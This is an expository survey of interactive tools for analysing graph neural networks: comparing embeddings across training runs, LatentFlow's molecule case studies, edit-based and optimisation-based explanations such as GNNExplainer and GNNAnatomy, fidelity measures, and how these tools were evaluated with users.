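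If a developer trains the same GCN on Cora twice from different random weights, each paper's 16-number embedding will differ between runs. Subtracting one embedding from the other doesn't give a meaningful comparison, because a model's embeddings can all be rotated without changing its predictions, so the fifth number in one run has no particular relation to the fifth number in the other. If the second model has 64 dimensions instead of 16, the subtraction isn't possible.

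In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) list the changes that researchers often treat as harmless:

| Change to the whole embedding | Distances between nodes | Angles between nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the dimensions | Same | Same |
| Rotate or reflect | Same | Same |
| Multiply every number by the same positive factor | All scaled by that factor | Same |
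| Add the same vector to every node | Same | Usually different |
| Apply any invertible matrix | Usually different | Usually different |

The first three changes preserve every node's nearest neighbours, whether the analyst measures closeness by distance or by angle. The fourth preserves them only if the analyst uses distance.

Procrustes alignment compares two embeddings by rotating one until it lies as close as possible to the other. The basic method needs both embeddings to have the same number of dimensions, and it works well only if they differ mainly by a rotation. For their tool *Embedding Comparator*, Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2022) interviewed 13 people who work with embeddings and found that some distrusted alignment because its results seemed unreliable.

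It is usually simpler to compare properties that don't depend on the coordinates, such as each node's nearest neighbours, which nodes belong to the same cluster, and how well the clusters agree with known labels.

Jaccard similarity is the usual measure for comparing the lists of a node's $k$ nearest neighbours in two latent spaces. It is the number of nodes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. CorGIE uses Jaccard distance, which is one minus this similarity, for neighbours in the graph.

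Suppose one model gives each paper two numbers and another gives it three. Paper P is at (0, 0) in the first and at (5, 5, 5) in the second. The other papers are here:

| Paper | First model | Distance from P | Second model | Distance from P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | (1, 0) | 1 | (5, 5, 7) | 2 |
| R | (0, 2) | 2 | (9, 5, 5) | 4 |
| S | (3, 0) | 3 | (5, 6, 5) | 1 |
| T | (0, 4) | 4 | (5, 2, 5) | 3 |

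With $k = 2$, P's nearest neighbours are Q and R in the first model and S and Q in the second. The two lists contain three distinct papers and share only Q, so the overlap is 1/3.

An overlap of 1/3 is no better than chance when there are only four papers to choose from, because two random lists of two have an average overlap of 0.39. In a network the size of Cora, two random lists of 50 would average about 0.01, so an overlap of 1/3 would be far above chance. It would also mean that the lists shared half their papers, since 25 shared papers out of 75 distinct ones is 1/3.

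Neighbour overlap is a sensible default for comparing graph embeddings, but it can miss important differences. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 measures of similarity between embeddings. Measures based on neighbours did well on graphs overall, though no measure won every test. One set of tests used GraphSAGE, a GNN that samples each node's neighbours, on the Flickr network. There, neighbour overlap fell with the distance between layers almost exactly as expected (a correlation of 0.97), but it scored only 0.43 out of 1 at distinguishing models trained on true labels from those trained on partly or wholly random ones.

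### How much changes by chance

Training the same model on the same data with a new random seed can change many of a node's nearest neighbours in the embedding space. In *The Effects of Randomness on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, Schumacher, Wolf and colleagues (2020) ran five embedding methods 30 times each on the same networks. For three of the methods, between 20% and 80% of a node's nearest neighbours matched between two runs, depending heavily on the network. For GraphSAGE, the only GNN tested, almost none matched. Classifiers trained on embeddings from different runs had nearly the same accuracy but often made different mistakes.

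Some of this instability is harmless. For the same three methods, the angles between a node and its neighbours barely changed from run to run. If a node has 100 neighbours at nearly the same distance, a tiny shift can change which 20 of them are nearest. This explanation doesn't apply to GraphSAGE, whose angles also changed a lot.

*The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier, 2026), a newer study by an overlapping team, covers more than 150,000 embeddings with 4 to 4,096 dimensions. Neighbour overlap rarely came close to 1. For GraphSAGE, it rose to a fairly low peak at intermediate dimensions and then fell. The researchers warn that differences from the 2020 results may come from the software and training setup. Both studies trained the embeddings before the classifiers, so a GNN trained directly on labels may behave differently.

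A developer who adds a layer and sees 60% of the neighbours change can't yet attribute the change to the layer, because retraining the old model with a new seed might change just as many.

### Earlier tools for comparing embeddings

Li, Njotoprawiro and colleagues (2018) built *EmbeddingVis* with machine-learning experts at the messaging service WeChat. It places t-SNE plots of several embeddings side by side and draws curves between the points that represent the same node. The paper's examples are DeepWalk, node2vec and struc2vec, which are based on random walks and are not GNNs.

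EmbeddingVis also uses regression to find out which node properties an embedding preserves. The regression predicts the distance between two nodes' embeddings from how much the nodes differ in measures such as degree. Degree was by far the most important measure for struc2vec, scoring 71%, but it scored less than 1% for the other two methods. Their embeddings mostly reflected within-module degree, which compares a node's links inside its community with the average there.

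The second result may be misleading, because the regression could be using within-module degree mainly to detect which nodes share a community. Two nodes in the same community have exactly the same within-module degree if they have equally many links within it, while nodes in different communities rarely match exactly.

The Embedding Comparator calculates the neighbour overlap of every object and lists those with the lowest and highest overlap first. Boggust and colleagues used it to compare word embeddings before and after training on film reviews. Training had moved "bore" from near "carry" to near "dull". It had also moved the number 7 towards positive adjectives, because reviewers use it as a rating. The ranking lets a user find such changes without guessing in advance that numbers are worth checking. With a GNN, though, nodes whose neighbours change with every new random seed could fill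 the top of the list.

*Emblaze*, by Sivaraman, Wu and Perer (2022), animates the points from one projection to the next. It draws a line along each point's path, which is wider and darker when more of the point's neighbours have changed. The tool also suggests groups to examine by clustering points that gained and lost the same neighbours. If one point gains neighbours a and b, another gains a and c, and both lose d, their gains have a Jaccard distance of 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 and their losses a distance of 0. The clustering uses the average, 0.33, as the distance between the two points. Groups are useful because a tight group can move together while each member keeps most of its neighbours, and a list of individual points could miss that move.

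### LatentFlow

These tools compare a few embeddings, but a five-layer model trained for 20 epochs produces 100. LatentFlow, which Liu and colleagues released in July 2026, shows such a collection as a grid. They developed it over five months with one computational chemist, who also carried out both case studies.

LatentFlow clusters the molecules separately for each combination of layer and epoch. The chemist can choose the clustering method and its settings. HDBSCAN, for example, finds dense regions and leaves outliers unclustered, while PG-Means determines the number of clusters automatically.

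Each cell of the grid contains one rectangle per cluster, and a larger rectangle means more molecules. Bands connect the clusters in neighbouring cells, and a band's width shows how many molecules go from one cluster to the other. LatentFlow extends the Sankey diagram, which normally runs in one direction, to two, so the chemist can follow molecules from layer to layer along red bands and from epoch to epoch along green ones. The axes can also represent other things, such as different versions of a model.

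The bands become hard to follow when there are many cells, so LatentFlow also shades the gaps between cells by the share of molecules that change cluster. Each cell's background shows either the number of clusters or how well the clusters match labels the chemist uploaded.

Selecting a cell opens a scatterplot of its molecules. To make the plots comparable, LatentFlow uses the same PCA directions for all model states, and versions of t-SNE and UMAP that keep the layouts consistent. Sharing PCA directions makes sense within a single training run, where each epoch continues from the last. But two models trained separately can have differently rotated latent spaces, and shared directions don't correct for that.

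The chemist can then select a cluster and see the molecules nearest its centre, the fragments they have in common, and the range of true and predicted values. The tool also reports the molecules' Tanimoto similarity, a standard measure of how many structural features two molecules share. To search, the chemist draws a fragment, and LatentFlow highlights every molecule that contains it.

### Adjusted mutual information

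One of LatentFlow's measures of agreement between clusters and labels is adjusted mutual information (AMI). Ordinary mutual information measures how much easier it is to guess a molecule's label if you know its cluster:

$$I(U,V) = \sum_{u,v} p_{uv} \log_2 \frac{p_{uv}}{p_u\, p_v}$$

Here $p_{uv}$ is the share of molecules that are in cluster $u$ and have label $v$, $p_u$ is the share in cluster $u$, and $p_v$ is the share with label $v$.

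Random clusters score above zero on average, as *Improved mutual information measure for classification and community detection* (2019) explains, because some agreement happens by luck. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010) studied corrections for this in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*. A common form of AMI is

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I - E[I]}{\frac{1}{2}\big(H(U) + H(V)\big) - E[I]}$$

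$E[I]$ is the average mutual information over random assignments with the same cluster and label sizes. $H(U) = -\sum_u p_u \log_2 p_u$ is the entropy of the clusters, and $H(V)$ is the entropy of the labels. AMI is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 on average for random clusters.

Take eight molecules, of which four are aryl (with aromatic rings) and four are alkyl (mostly chains):

| Clusters | Mutual information | Random average | AMI |
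|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters of four, one all aryl and one all alkyl | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Two clusters of four, each with three of one type and one of the other | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Four clusters of two, none of them mixed | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

In the last row, no cluster mixes the two types, yet AMI is only 0.53 because there are more clusters than labels. AMI can therefore fall during training just because the clusters become finer.

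### A solubility model over 20 epochs

In the first case, the solubility model's latent space went from separating aryl and alkyl molecules to ordering molecules by solubility. The chemist used LatentFlow to see when this happened, uploading the aryl and alkyl labels and colouring the cells by AMI. Early epochs were dark, which meant high agreement with the labels, and later ones were lighter. Most of the movement between clusters also took place early.

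The pattern was clearest in a layer called gnn3, so the chemist opened its scatterplots for epochs 0, 3 and 19. The two types had begun to mix by epoch 3 and were fully mixed by epoch 19, when the order by solubility was also clear.

The chemist next compared two clusters from epoch 19. Cluster 0 had higher predicted solubility, and the molecules near its centre shared methane-like fragments. Those near the centre of Cluster 1 had aromatic rings and chlorine. This resembled the earlier division between alkyl and aryl, so the chemist examined individual molecules. Those in Cluster 0 were mostly small and simple, while those in Cluster 1 were larger and consistently contained halogens such as chlorine. Liu and colleagues therefore attribute the separation to size and halogens.

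The overall shift is fairly convincing because it also appears in the scatterplots, which don't depend on the clusters. The fall in AMI alone could have come from finer clusters. The early agreement with the aryl and alkyl labels probably required little learning, since the input to a molecular GNN usually includes whether each atom is aromatic.

The explanation of the two clusters is weaker. If the types were fully mixed at epoch 19, it is odd that the typical molecules of the two clusters still differed by type. The molecules near the centres may not be representative, or the mixing may have been less complete than it looked. Counting the aryl and alkyl molecules in each cluster would settle this. Also, if the model has arranged the molecules by solubility, the clusters will differ in anything correlated with solubility, including size and chlorine, whether or not the model relies on it.

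### Two catalyst models

In the second case, the chemist compared two versions of DimeNet, a GNN that uses the three-dimensional shape of a molecule. Both predict a catalyst's selectivity, or how strongly it favours one product over another. Molecules bend and twist into different shapes, called conformers. One model, "noaug", was trained on a single conformer per molecule, and the other, "10conf", on several. The extra conformers had reduced the error and improved predictions for unfamiliar catalysts, but the chemist wanted to know how they had changed the latent space.

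The grid had one row per model and one column per layer. In the first three layers, output_block_0 to output_block_2, the gaps between the rows were pale, so the two models grouped most molecules in the same way. The gap was darker at the fourth layer, output_block_3, and the chemist opened the scatterplots there. In the noaug plot, molecules with high and low selectivity were mixed within the same clusters, whereas in the 10conf plot, selectivity changed steadily from left to right.

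The chemist then searched for a phosphite group, a fragment containing phosphorus and oxygen. Almost all the matching molecules were in one cluster in noaug but spread over several in 10conf, including Clusters 1, 4 and 5. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that noaug grouped molecules mainly by a shared fragment, while 10conf also captured other differences between them. In the last layer of 10conf, one cluster contained flexible molecules with low selectivity, which made chemical sense.

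The contrast in the scatterplots fits the lower error of 10conf, but the phosphite search is harder to interpret. If noaug had fewer clusters at that layer, its phosphite molecules would be more likely to fall in the same cluster, whatever the model had learned. The comparison would be fairer with the same number of clusters in both models.

The shading of the gaps raises a similar problem. Cluster 1 in one model doesn't necessarily correspond to Cluster 1 in the other, so someone has to match the clusters before counting how many molecules changed. Liu and colleagues don't give a rule for matching them, and a different rule could give a different count. They also compare only one training run of each model, so some of the divergence might come only from different random seeds.

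### Did the model change, or only the clusters?

A small change in embeddings can produce a large change in clusters. Suppose six molecules lie on a line at 0, 0.5, 1, 2.9, 3.4 and 3.9, and the clustering method joins any two molecules less than 2 apart. The gap in the middle is 1.9, so all six form one cluster. In the next epoch, the last three molecules move 0.2 to the right, which widens the gap to 2.1 and splits the cluster in two. A chart of the clusters shows half the molecules switching to a new cluster, although no molecule has moved more than 0.2 and each keeps the same two nearest neighbours.

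Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their findings depend heavily on the choice of clustering and projection. They let users adjust both and suggest that a future version could recommend settings that give consistent results. Adjustable settings also make it easier for users to keep changing them until a pleasing pattern appears, so it would be better to fix the settings before comparing the models.

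To separate the two explanations, the chemist could first keep the embeddings fixed and vary only the clustering. AMI can compare two sets of clusters as well as clusters and labels, and it doesn't depend on how the clusters are numbered. If clusters made from the same embedding with different reasonable settings have an AMI of only 0.6, and the two models' clusters have an AMI of 0.55, the clustering could account for most of the apparent difference. If the figures are 0.95 and 0.55, it probably can't.

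The next step is to retrain the models until there are five runs of noaug and five of 10conf, and to cluster them all with the same settings. This gives 20 pairs of runs of the same kind and 25 mixed pairs. If the extra shapes matter, the mixed pairs should agree less. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the true division would show the largest difference by chance less than 1% of the time. The chemist could also check whether the models diverge at output_block_3 every time. The neighbour overlap between the same pairs of runs should also show the difference, and it doesn't require clustering.

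For the solubility model, an analyst can check this without the clusters or the projection. At each epoch, the analyst finds every molecule's ten nearest neighbours in the latent space, then calculates what share of them have the same type as the molecule, aryl or alkyl, and how far their solubility is from the molecule's on average. If, in several training runs, the share falls towards what random neighbours would give while the difference in solubility shrinks, the model has reorganised the molecules in the way the chemist described.

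## Testing a suspected cause

The chemist who used LatentFlow noticed that molecules with low predicted solubility often contained chlorine, but this doesn't show that the model relies on chlorine. An analyst needs a test that could disprove that suspicion. Some interactive tools let the analyst edit the graph and run the model again. Others run an explanation algorithm, which searches for the parts of the input that matter most to a prediction, or train a simple model to imitate the GNN.

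### Removing one citation

*InteractiveGNNExplainer*, from November 2025, lets a user add or remove nodes and edges. After each edit, it reruns the trained model and updates all the views.

Its main example is node 1536 of Cora, a theory paper that a two-layer GCN misclassifies as neural networks. The GCN also assigns three of the paper's four neighbours to neural networks. The user suspects that these three are causing the error and removes the edge to one of them, node 2580. The prediction changes to theory, and the paper's point moves towards the theory cluster in the embedding plot.

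This is better evidence than a pattern in a chart, because only the edge changed, so its removal must have caused the new prediction. But *InteractiveGNNExplainer* also presents the result as evidence that errors spread from one paper to the next, which doesn't follow. A GCN passes along vectors computed from the papers' words, not its predictions, so the wrong prediction for node 2580 can't itself cause another error. Node 1536's four neighbours, including node 2580, are all theory papers, which gives it a perfect label consistency of 1 by GNNLens's measure.

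Removing the edge took away node 2580's words, but it also cut off any papers that node 1536 could reach only through node 2580, and it gave everything else more weight. When a node goes from four neighbours to three, the weight of its own vector in the GCN's sum rises from 1/5 = 0.20 to 1/4 = 0.25, and the weight of each remaining neighbour rises by about 12%. Perhaps the paper's own words already pointed to theory, and a little more weight on them was enough for the model to predict it.

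The user could check this by restoring the edge and instead removing the one to the correctly classified neighbour. If the misclassified neighbours are the problem, this shouldn't correct the prediction. If it does, the extra weight on the paper's own words is a more likely cause. The user could also replace node 2580 with a theory paper that the GCN classifies correctly, since the tool can copy a new node's features from a template. This would change the neighbour's words but keep the number of neighbours the same.

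The case study gives only the predicted topics, but it would also help to know their probabilities. If the probability of theory rose from 49% to 51%, the paper was already on the boundary and almost any edit might have changed the prediction. A rise from 10% to 90% would mean that this edge had an unusually large effect.

This test covers only one paper. If the GCN misclassified 500 papers with four edges each, a script could test removing each edge separately in 2,000 runs of a small model. It should also test a sample of correctly classified papers, because removing edges may spoil as many predictions as it corrects.

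### When the edited graph is unlike the training data

A model's prediction for an edited graph is informative only if the graph resembles those the model learned from. Lu (2026) explains in the dissertation *ML-Assisted Visual Analytics for Reasoning Complex Networks* that removing part of a graph can leave a structure unlike any in the original data, and that models often misclassify such structures. A changed prediction may therefore be due to the graph's unusual structure rather than the importance of the removed part.

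Removing one citation from Cora is fairly safe, because papers with three neighbours are common. Removing a ring of six carbon atoms from a molecule is much riskier, because it may leave fragments that aren't a molecule. Adding nodes can cause the same problem. *InteractiveGNNExplainer* can give a new node a row of zeros as its features, but the average Cora paper has about 18 ones. A sensible control is to make several random edits of the same size. If removing any six atoms changes the prediction as much as removing the ring does, the ring matters no more to the prediction than other atoms do.

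Editing also answers a narrower question than retraining does. Liu and colleagues retrained their film recommender without the user features and learned that a model could work without them. The original model could still have relied heavily on those features, since a model can use information it doesn't need. Blanking them out in the finished model would have shown whether it used them.

Even a perfect edit shows only what causes the prediction, which can differ from what causes the outcome in the world. Lu's dissertation also describes a tool in which a GNN predicts a cancer patient's risk from the network of staff providing care. The user can change the network and see how the predicted risk changes. If adding a specialist raises the predicted risk, the model may have learned that very ill patients see more specialists. In that case, keeping the specialist away would lower the prediction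 but not help the patient. Lu designed the tool to reduce such confounding and treats its results as hypotheses about interventions.

### Letting a program search for the edits

GNNViz, an earlier tool, searches for edits automatically. *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?* (Sun, Valente and colleagues, 2021) describes its three modes. "Preserve" looks for a sparse version of the graph that keeps the prediction, "Promote" looks for changes that correct a wrong prediction, and "Attack" looks for changes that make a correct prediction wrong.

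The program can remove any existing edge and add any missing one. Trying every combination would take too long, so it gives each possible change a number between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts all the numbers to improve a score. The score rewards the desired prediction and the removal of edges, and penalises adding them. The program can then make the changes whose numbers exceed a threshold such as 0.5. It can also search for one set of changes that works for a group of nodes, which would suit a focal group.

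A successful search is weaker evidence than a successful edit that the analyst chose in advance. Each of Cora's 3.7 million pairs of nodes is a possible change, and as Sun and colleagues point out, changing a few edges can easily fool a well-trained GNN. The changes that the program finds may exploit a weakness unrelated to the original mistake. And since the score rewards removing edges in every mode, an attack doesn't necessarily find the smallest change that works.

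### What GNNExplainer optimises

GNNExplainer is the most common explanation algorithm in these tools. Sun and colleagues describe it as a special case of their search, limited to removing edges. *InteractiveGNNExplainer* draws the selected edges as thicker lines in the graph and lists their scores.

The method looks for a small part of the graph that has as much mutual information as possible with the model's prediction. In practice, it learns a mask $M$ with one number per edge by minimising

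$$-\log P\big(\hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big) + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \sigma(M_{ij})$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's original prediction, $X$ contains the node features, and $A$ is a table with a 1 for each pair of nodes that share an edge and a 0 for every other pair. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns each number in the mask into a weight between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies each edge by its weight. The first term is small if the model still confidently makes the same prediction. The second term keeps the explanation short, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each edge. A similar mask can score the features.

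For example, suppose that a GNN assigns a paper with two neighbours, B and C, to theory with a probability of 0.90. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each edge be either fully on or fully off:

| Edges kept | Probability of theory | Total with λ = 0.10 | Total with λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.90 | 0.305 | 0.205 |
| Only B | 0.85 | 0.263 | 0.213 |
| Only C | 0.50 | 0.793 | 0.743 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 1.204 | 1.204 |

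The best explanation is B alone when λ = 0.10, and both neighbours when λ = 0.05. The model is the same in both cases, so the length of an explanation depends partly on the setting of λ.

The four edges for node 1536 had scores of 0.73 or 0.74, which hardly distinguished one neighbour from another. Removing the edge to node 2580 therefore couldn't confirm that GNNExplainer had found the right neighbour, although *InteractiveGNNExplainer* describes the result as confirming the findings about the edges' influence.

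### Sufficiency and necessity

Two fidelity measures test an explanation by running the GNN on edited graphs. For a set of $n$ graphs, they are

$$\text{fid}^- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{g} \big|p(g) - p(g_{\text{only}})\big| \qquad \text{fid}^+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{g} \big|p(g) - p(g_{\text{without}})\big|$$

$p$ is the GNN's probability for the graph's class. $g_{\text{only}}$ keeps only the edges in the explanation, and $g_{\text{without}}$ keeps all the others. A low fid⁻ means the explanation is sufficient, because its edges alone give nearly the same prediction. A high fid⁺ means the explanation is necessary, because the prediction changes without it.

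The same measures work for a single node. In the example, suppose the explanation is the edge to B. Keeping only that edge gives fid⁻ = |0.90 − 0.85| = 0.05, and removing it gives fid⁺ = |0.90 − 0.50| = 0.40. The edge is close to sufficient, and the model's confidence depends heavily on it.

Now suppose that C is as informative as B, so that either neighbour alone gives a probability of 0.85. Then fid⁺ for B falls to 0.05, the same as for C, and each looks unnecessary, even though removing both lowers the probability to 0.30. Neighbours in graphs tend to resemble each other, so duplicated evidence is common, and a low fid⁺ doesn't prove that the model ignores an edge.

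The measures also ignore the direction of the change, so fid⁺ rises whether removing an edge makes the model more or less confident. Because both measures rely on edited graphs, a high fid⁺ may only mean that the remaining graph is unlike those the model was trained on.

### Explanations that change with the random seed

An explanation is of little use if it changes whenever a developer retrains the model. In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) tested GNNExplainer on problems where network theory suggests what the answer should be.

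In the first problem, GNNs had to distinguish two kinds of artificial 300-node graph. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, edges join random pairs of nodes. Barabási–Albert graphs grow one node at a time, and each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links, which creates a few large hubs. The second problem used randomised versions of four real networks: the Internet, US airports, human proteins and a web of trust between users of encryption software. For each network, the GNNs had to distinguish three degrees of randomisation, with 100 graphs of each.

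Every node had four features: its degree, its neighbours' average degree, its clustering coefficient (the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked) and its core number. A node's core number is the largest $k$ for which it belongs to a group where every member is linked to at least $k$ others in the group.

The researchers used three architectures (GCN, graph attention network and graph isomorphism network) with one to four layers. They trained an original version of each combination, one with 16-dimensional embeddings and one with a different random seed, for a total of 36 models per problem. All the models reached 100% accuracy. GNNExplainer then scored the importance of each feature from 0 to 1.

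The scores changed with the architecture, the number of layers, the embedding size and the seed. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov call the variation between seeds quite extreme in some cases. On the artificial graphs, the neighbours' average degree and the core number often scored as high as degree or higher. The researchers had expected degree to be the most important feature, since the two kinds of artificial graph differ mainly in how degrees are distributed. Only the clustering coefficient had a consistent score on these graphs, and it was always low, as theory predicts.

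An explanation based on core number could be correct despite the mismatch with theory. If each new node in a Barabási–Albert graph arrives with three links, almost every node ends up with a core number of exactly 3, whereas core numbers vary in an Erdős–Rényi graph of the same size. A model could therefore tell the two kinds of graph apart by core number alone.

The dependence on the seed is a more serious problem with two possible causes. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge that a new seed may have produced a model that uses different features, or that GNNExplainer may have found a different mask. When several features each suffice for perfect accuracy, models could easily differ in which they use. To separate the causes, a developer could run GNNExplainer ten times on one finished model. If those ten explanations match but the explanations for ten retrained models don't, the models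 use different features. If the ten explanations of the same model differ, the explainer is unreliable.

The study also covers only feature scores for whole graphs. GNNExplainer's main purpose is to find small, distinctive subgraphs, which these random graphs don't have. Its edge scores on Cora may be either more or less stable than the feature scores in the study. An interactive tool could show how stable the scores are by repeating the explanation and drawing the spread of each score. If the spread were 0.05, users could see that the difference between 0.73 and 0.74 is too small to be meaningful.

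### An imitation that a person can read

Another approach is to train a simple model to reproduce the GNN's outputs and then study the simple model. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes several methods that fit such a model around a single prediction. Some of these methods use a second GNN as the simple model, and at least one of them needs a further explanation method to interpret that GNN.

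GNNAnatomy avoids this with an imitation that has only one layer. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GNNAnatomy*, built it to explain how GNNs classify whole graphs, and revised it substantially in June 2025. (Lu is the author of the dissertation above, and the team is a different one from that behind GNN 101.)

GNNAnatomy describes each graph by its graphlets, which are the possible shapes of a small connected graph. There are two shapes with three nodes, six with four and 21 with five, 29 in total. For each size, it calculates the share of connected groups of nodes that have each shape. Suppose nodes A, B and C form a triangle and D is connected only to C. The connected groups of three are ABC, which is a triangle, and ACD and BCD, which are chains, so the shares are 1/3 triangles and 2/3 chains. For large graphs, GNNAnatomy can estimate the shares from a sample.

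The 29 shares are the input to the imitation, which the researchers call the student. For each class, the student multiplies each share by a weight and adds up the results. It then turns the totals into probabilities. The student is trained to match the GNN's probabilities, including the wrong ones, whereas GNNLens's proxy models are trained on the true labels. Because the student has only one layer, the analyst can see how much each graphlet contributes to each class. GNNAnatomy ranks the graphlets by how strongly their contributions differ between two classes.

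### One class, several explanations

A single explanation per class can be too coarse. In Lu's example, a GNN may recognise some molecules that cause mutations by a nitro group (NO₂), others by a ring of six carbon atoms, and others by both.

GNNAnatomy lets the analyst choose which graphs to explain. A plot shows each graph as a point, with the first principal component of the GNN's embeddings on the horizontal axis and that of the 29 graphlet shares on the vertical axis. If two classes are far apart horizontally but overlap vertically, the GNN separates them although their overall structure is similar, so it must be using a subtler difference. The analyst can draw a loop around these graphs to get an explanation of that group alone. The tool then displays up to nine graphs from each class and highlights the chosen graphlet in them.

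Lu and colleagues used this on Reddit-Binary, a set of 2,000 threads in which nodes are users and edges are replies. The GNN distinguishes question-and-answer threads from ordinary discussions. The explanation for discussions as a class was a branching pattern, but the explanation for one group they selected was the pattern that characterised question-and-answer threads. They concluded that some discussions lack the branching pattern and that the GNN then uses the question-and-answer pattern instead.

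This kind of selection can be circular. If the analyst picks a group in which the classes are far apart on both axes, the graphlet shares must differ between the classes, and some graphlet will correlate with the GNN's output. An analyst who tries ten groups also looks at 290 combinations of group and graphlet. It would be safer to choose the group and graphlet using half the threads, and then check whether the explanation holds for the other half.

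The graphlets also limit what the tool can find. The largest has five nodes, so a ring of six carbon atoms appears only as chains of up to five. The GNN in these experiments receives each node's degree but not its type, so a nitro group looks like any other atom with three neighbours. XGNN and GNNInterpreter, which build an artificial graph that the GNN assigns to a class with high confidence, also often fail to find the rings in molecules, according to Yu and Gao (2025) in *MAGE*. Saha and Bandyopadhyay (2026) warn in *Certified Evaluation of Model-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* that an explanation with a high class score can be meaningless or cover only some of the patterns the model recognises. They propose a measure of how far an explanation falls short, with a guaranteed upper limit.

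### How faithful the explanations are

An early version of GNNAnatomy tested a graphlet by setting its share to zero and measuring how the output of the model imitating the GNN changed, which mainly tests the imitation. In the 2025 revision, Lu and colleagues use a much better test, removing edges from the actual graphs and running the GNN on them.

They report that every explanation was either sufficient (a low fid⁻) or necessary (a high fid⁺). The datasets included Reddit-Binary, MUTAG and BA-2Motif. MUTAG has 188 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. BA-2Motif has 1,000 artificial graphs with 25 nodes each. Half of them contain a "house", a square with a triangle for a roof, and the other half contain a ring of five nodes.

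| Explanation | Result | Interpretation by Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit-Binary, discussions | Low fid⁻ and low fid⁺ | Branching is so common that some of it survives the removal, and the GNN needs only a little |
| Reddit-Binary, questions and answers | High fid⁺ | Removing this pattern often creates branching, which the GNN takes as a sign of a discussion |
| BA-2Motif, houses | High fid⁺ | The GNN looks for a triangle and treats every graph without one as a ring |

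The interpretations for Reddit-Binary are plausible, and drawings of the edited threads support them. But a low fid⁺ would normally be evidence against the branching pattern, and a high fid⁺ evidence for the question-and-answer pattern, whereas here both results support the explanation that branching matters most. Fid⁺ is a weak test of that explanation if either a high or a low value would fit it. A better test would be to add branches to question-and-answer threads without removing anything, because the explanation clearly implies that the GNN should then change its classification.

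Lu and colleagues also checked whether the explanations resemble ordinary graphs. They compared the GNN's embeddings of the original graphs with its embeddings of the explanations alone, and the two sets were very similar in most classes. Two exceptions were the rings in BA-2Motif and a class of wheel-shaped graphs in another artificial dataset. The check is useful for fid⁻, which keeps only the explanation, but it doesn't cover the graphs that remain after the explanation is removed, which determine fid⁺.

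### When the student is right for the wrong reason

A student can match the GNN's outputs without using the same evidence, but an analyst should first check how closely the outputs match. In the early version, the student's probabilities on Reddit-Binary had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the GNN's, which doesn't establish that the two usually predict the same class. If the GNN gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the student gives 0.4 and 0.6, their cosine similarity is 0.92 even though they predict different classes. The share of graphs on which both predict the same class is easier to interpret. The 2025 revision adds two stricter measures of the distance between the probabilities.

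Close agreement between a student and the GNN does not show which feature the GNN relies on. In BA-2Motif, every house contains both a triangle and a square, and a ring of five nodes contains neither, so a student that detects triangles and one that detects squares could both match the GNN perfectly.

Lu and colleagues trained the student ten times, each time on 15 randomly chosen graphlets plus the triangle. The triangle ranked first in five runs, and a triangle with one extra edge ranked first in the other five. This shows that the student consistently relies most on triangles when they are available, but not that the GNN does. The student may do so only because a single triangle makes up a larger share of the three-node groups than a single square does of the four-node groups.

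The high fid⁺ for houses doesn't prove that the GNN relies on the triangle either, because removing the triangle's three edges also breaks the square, which shares one of them. To test the triangle alone, an analyst could take a graph with a ring and join two neighbours of the same node in a part without any loops. This creates a triangle but no square. If the GNN now predicts a house, a triangle is enough for that prediction. If it still predicts a ring, the student's explanation is at best incomplete.

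## Measuring whether the tools help analysts

Editing a graph can show whether a hypothesis about a GNN is right, but testing whether a visual tool helps analysts form good hypotheses requires an experiment with analysts. Most evaluations of graph tools only record what experts thought of the tool or what one expert found with it.

### What the evaluations measured

| Tool | Participants | Link to the designers | Task | Compared with | Outcome |
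|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNLens (2020) | 12 people with GNN experience | None were co-authors | Repeat a demonstrated workflow | Nothing | Average ratings from 3.67 to 4.50 out of 5 |
| CorGIE (2021) | Five GNN researchers | Two had advised on the design | About 30 minutes of use after a demonstration | Nothing | Favourable interviews |
| BiaScope (2022) | Four researchers | Two were collaborators, and the others worked at the same institute | A guided tour, then a loosely guided analysis | Nothing | Favourable interviews, usability score of 83 out of 100 |
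| InteractiveGNNExplainer (2025) | Case studies only | Presented by the developers | Explain chosen predictions | Nothing | Examples such as node 1536 |
| LatentFlow (2026) | One chemist | Helped to design the tool | Two case studies | Nothing | The chemist's findings |

To evaluate CorGIE, Liu and colleagues recruited an industrial researcher, three senior PhD students and an undergraduate. Two of them had met the designers a few months earlier, before seeing the tool, and had agreed that matching a graph to its embedding fitted the way they thought. Each session began with a demonstration of about 40 minutes. The participant then used CorGIE for about 30 minutes, on their own data or a prepared dataset, and answered questions.

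All five users wanted to use CorGIE in their research, and one called it "much easier than writing Python scripts". But some saw no need for the view of node features, and one pointed out that GNN researchers don't care about the actual words in Cora. The two who tried a near-final version found the screen too busy, so the designers changed the layout. The other three used the final version and were satisfied with it. This may be due to the new layout or to differences between the two groups.

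GNNLens has the largest and most independent group. Before the 12 experts tried it, however, Jin and colleagues showed them the case study on camera products and asked them to follow the same steps. The experts then rated statements about the tool from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| It helps me get an overview of the data and predictions | 4.50 |
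| I would recommend it to others who diagnose GNNs | 4.42 |
| It helps me identify error patterns | 4.25 |
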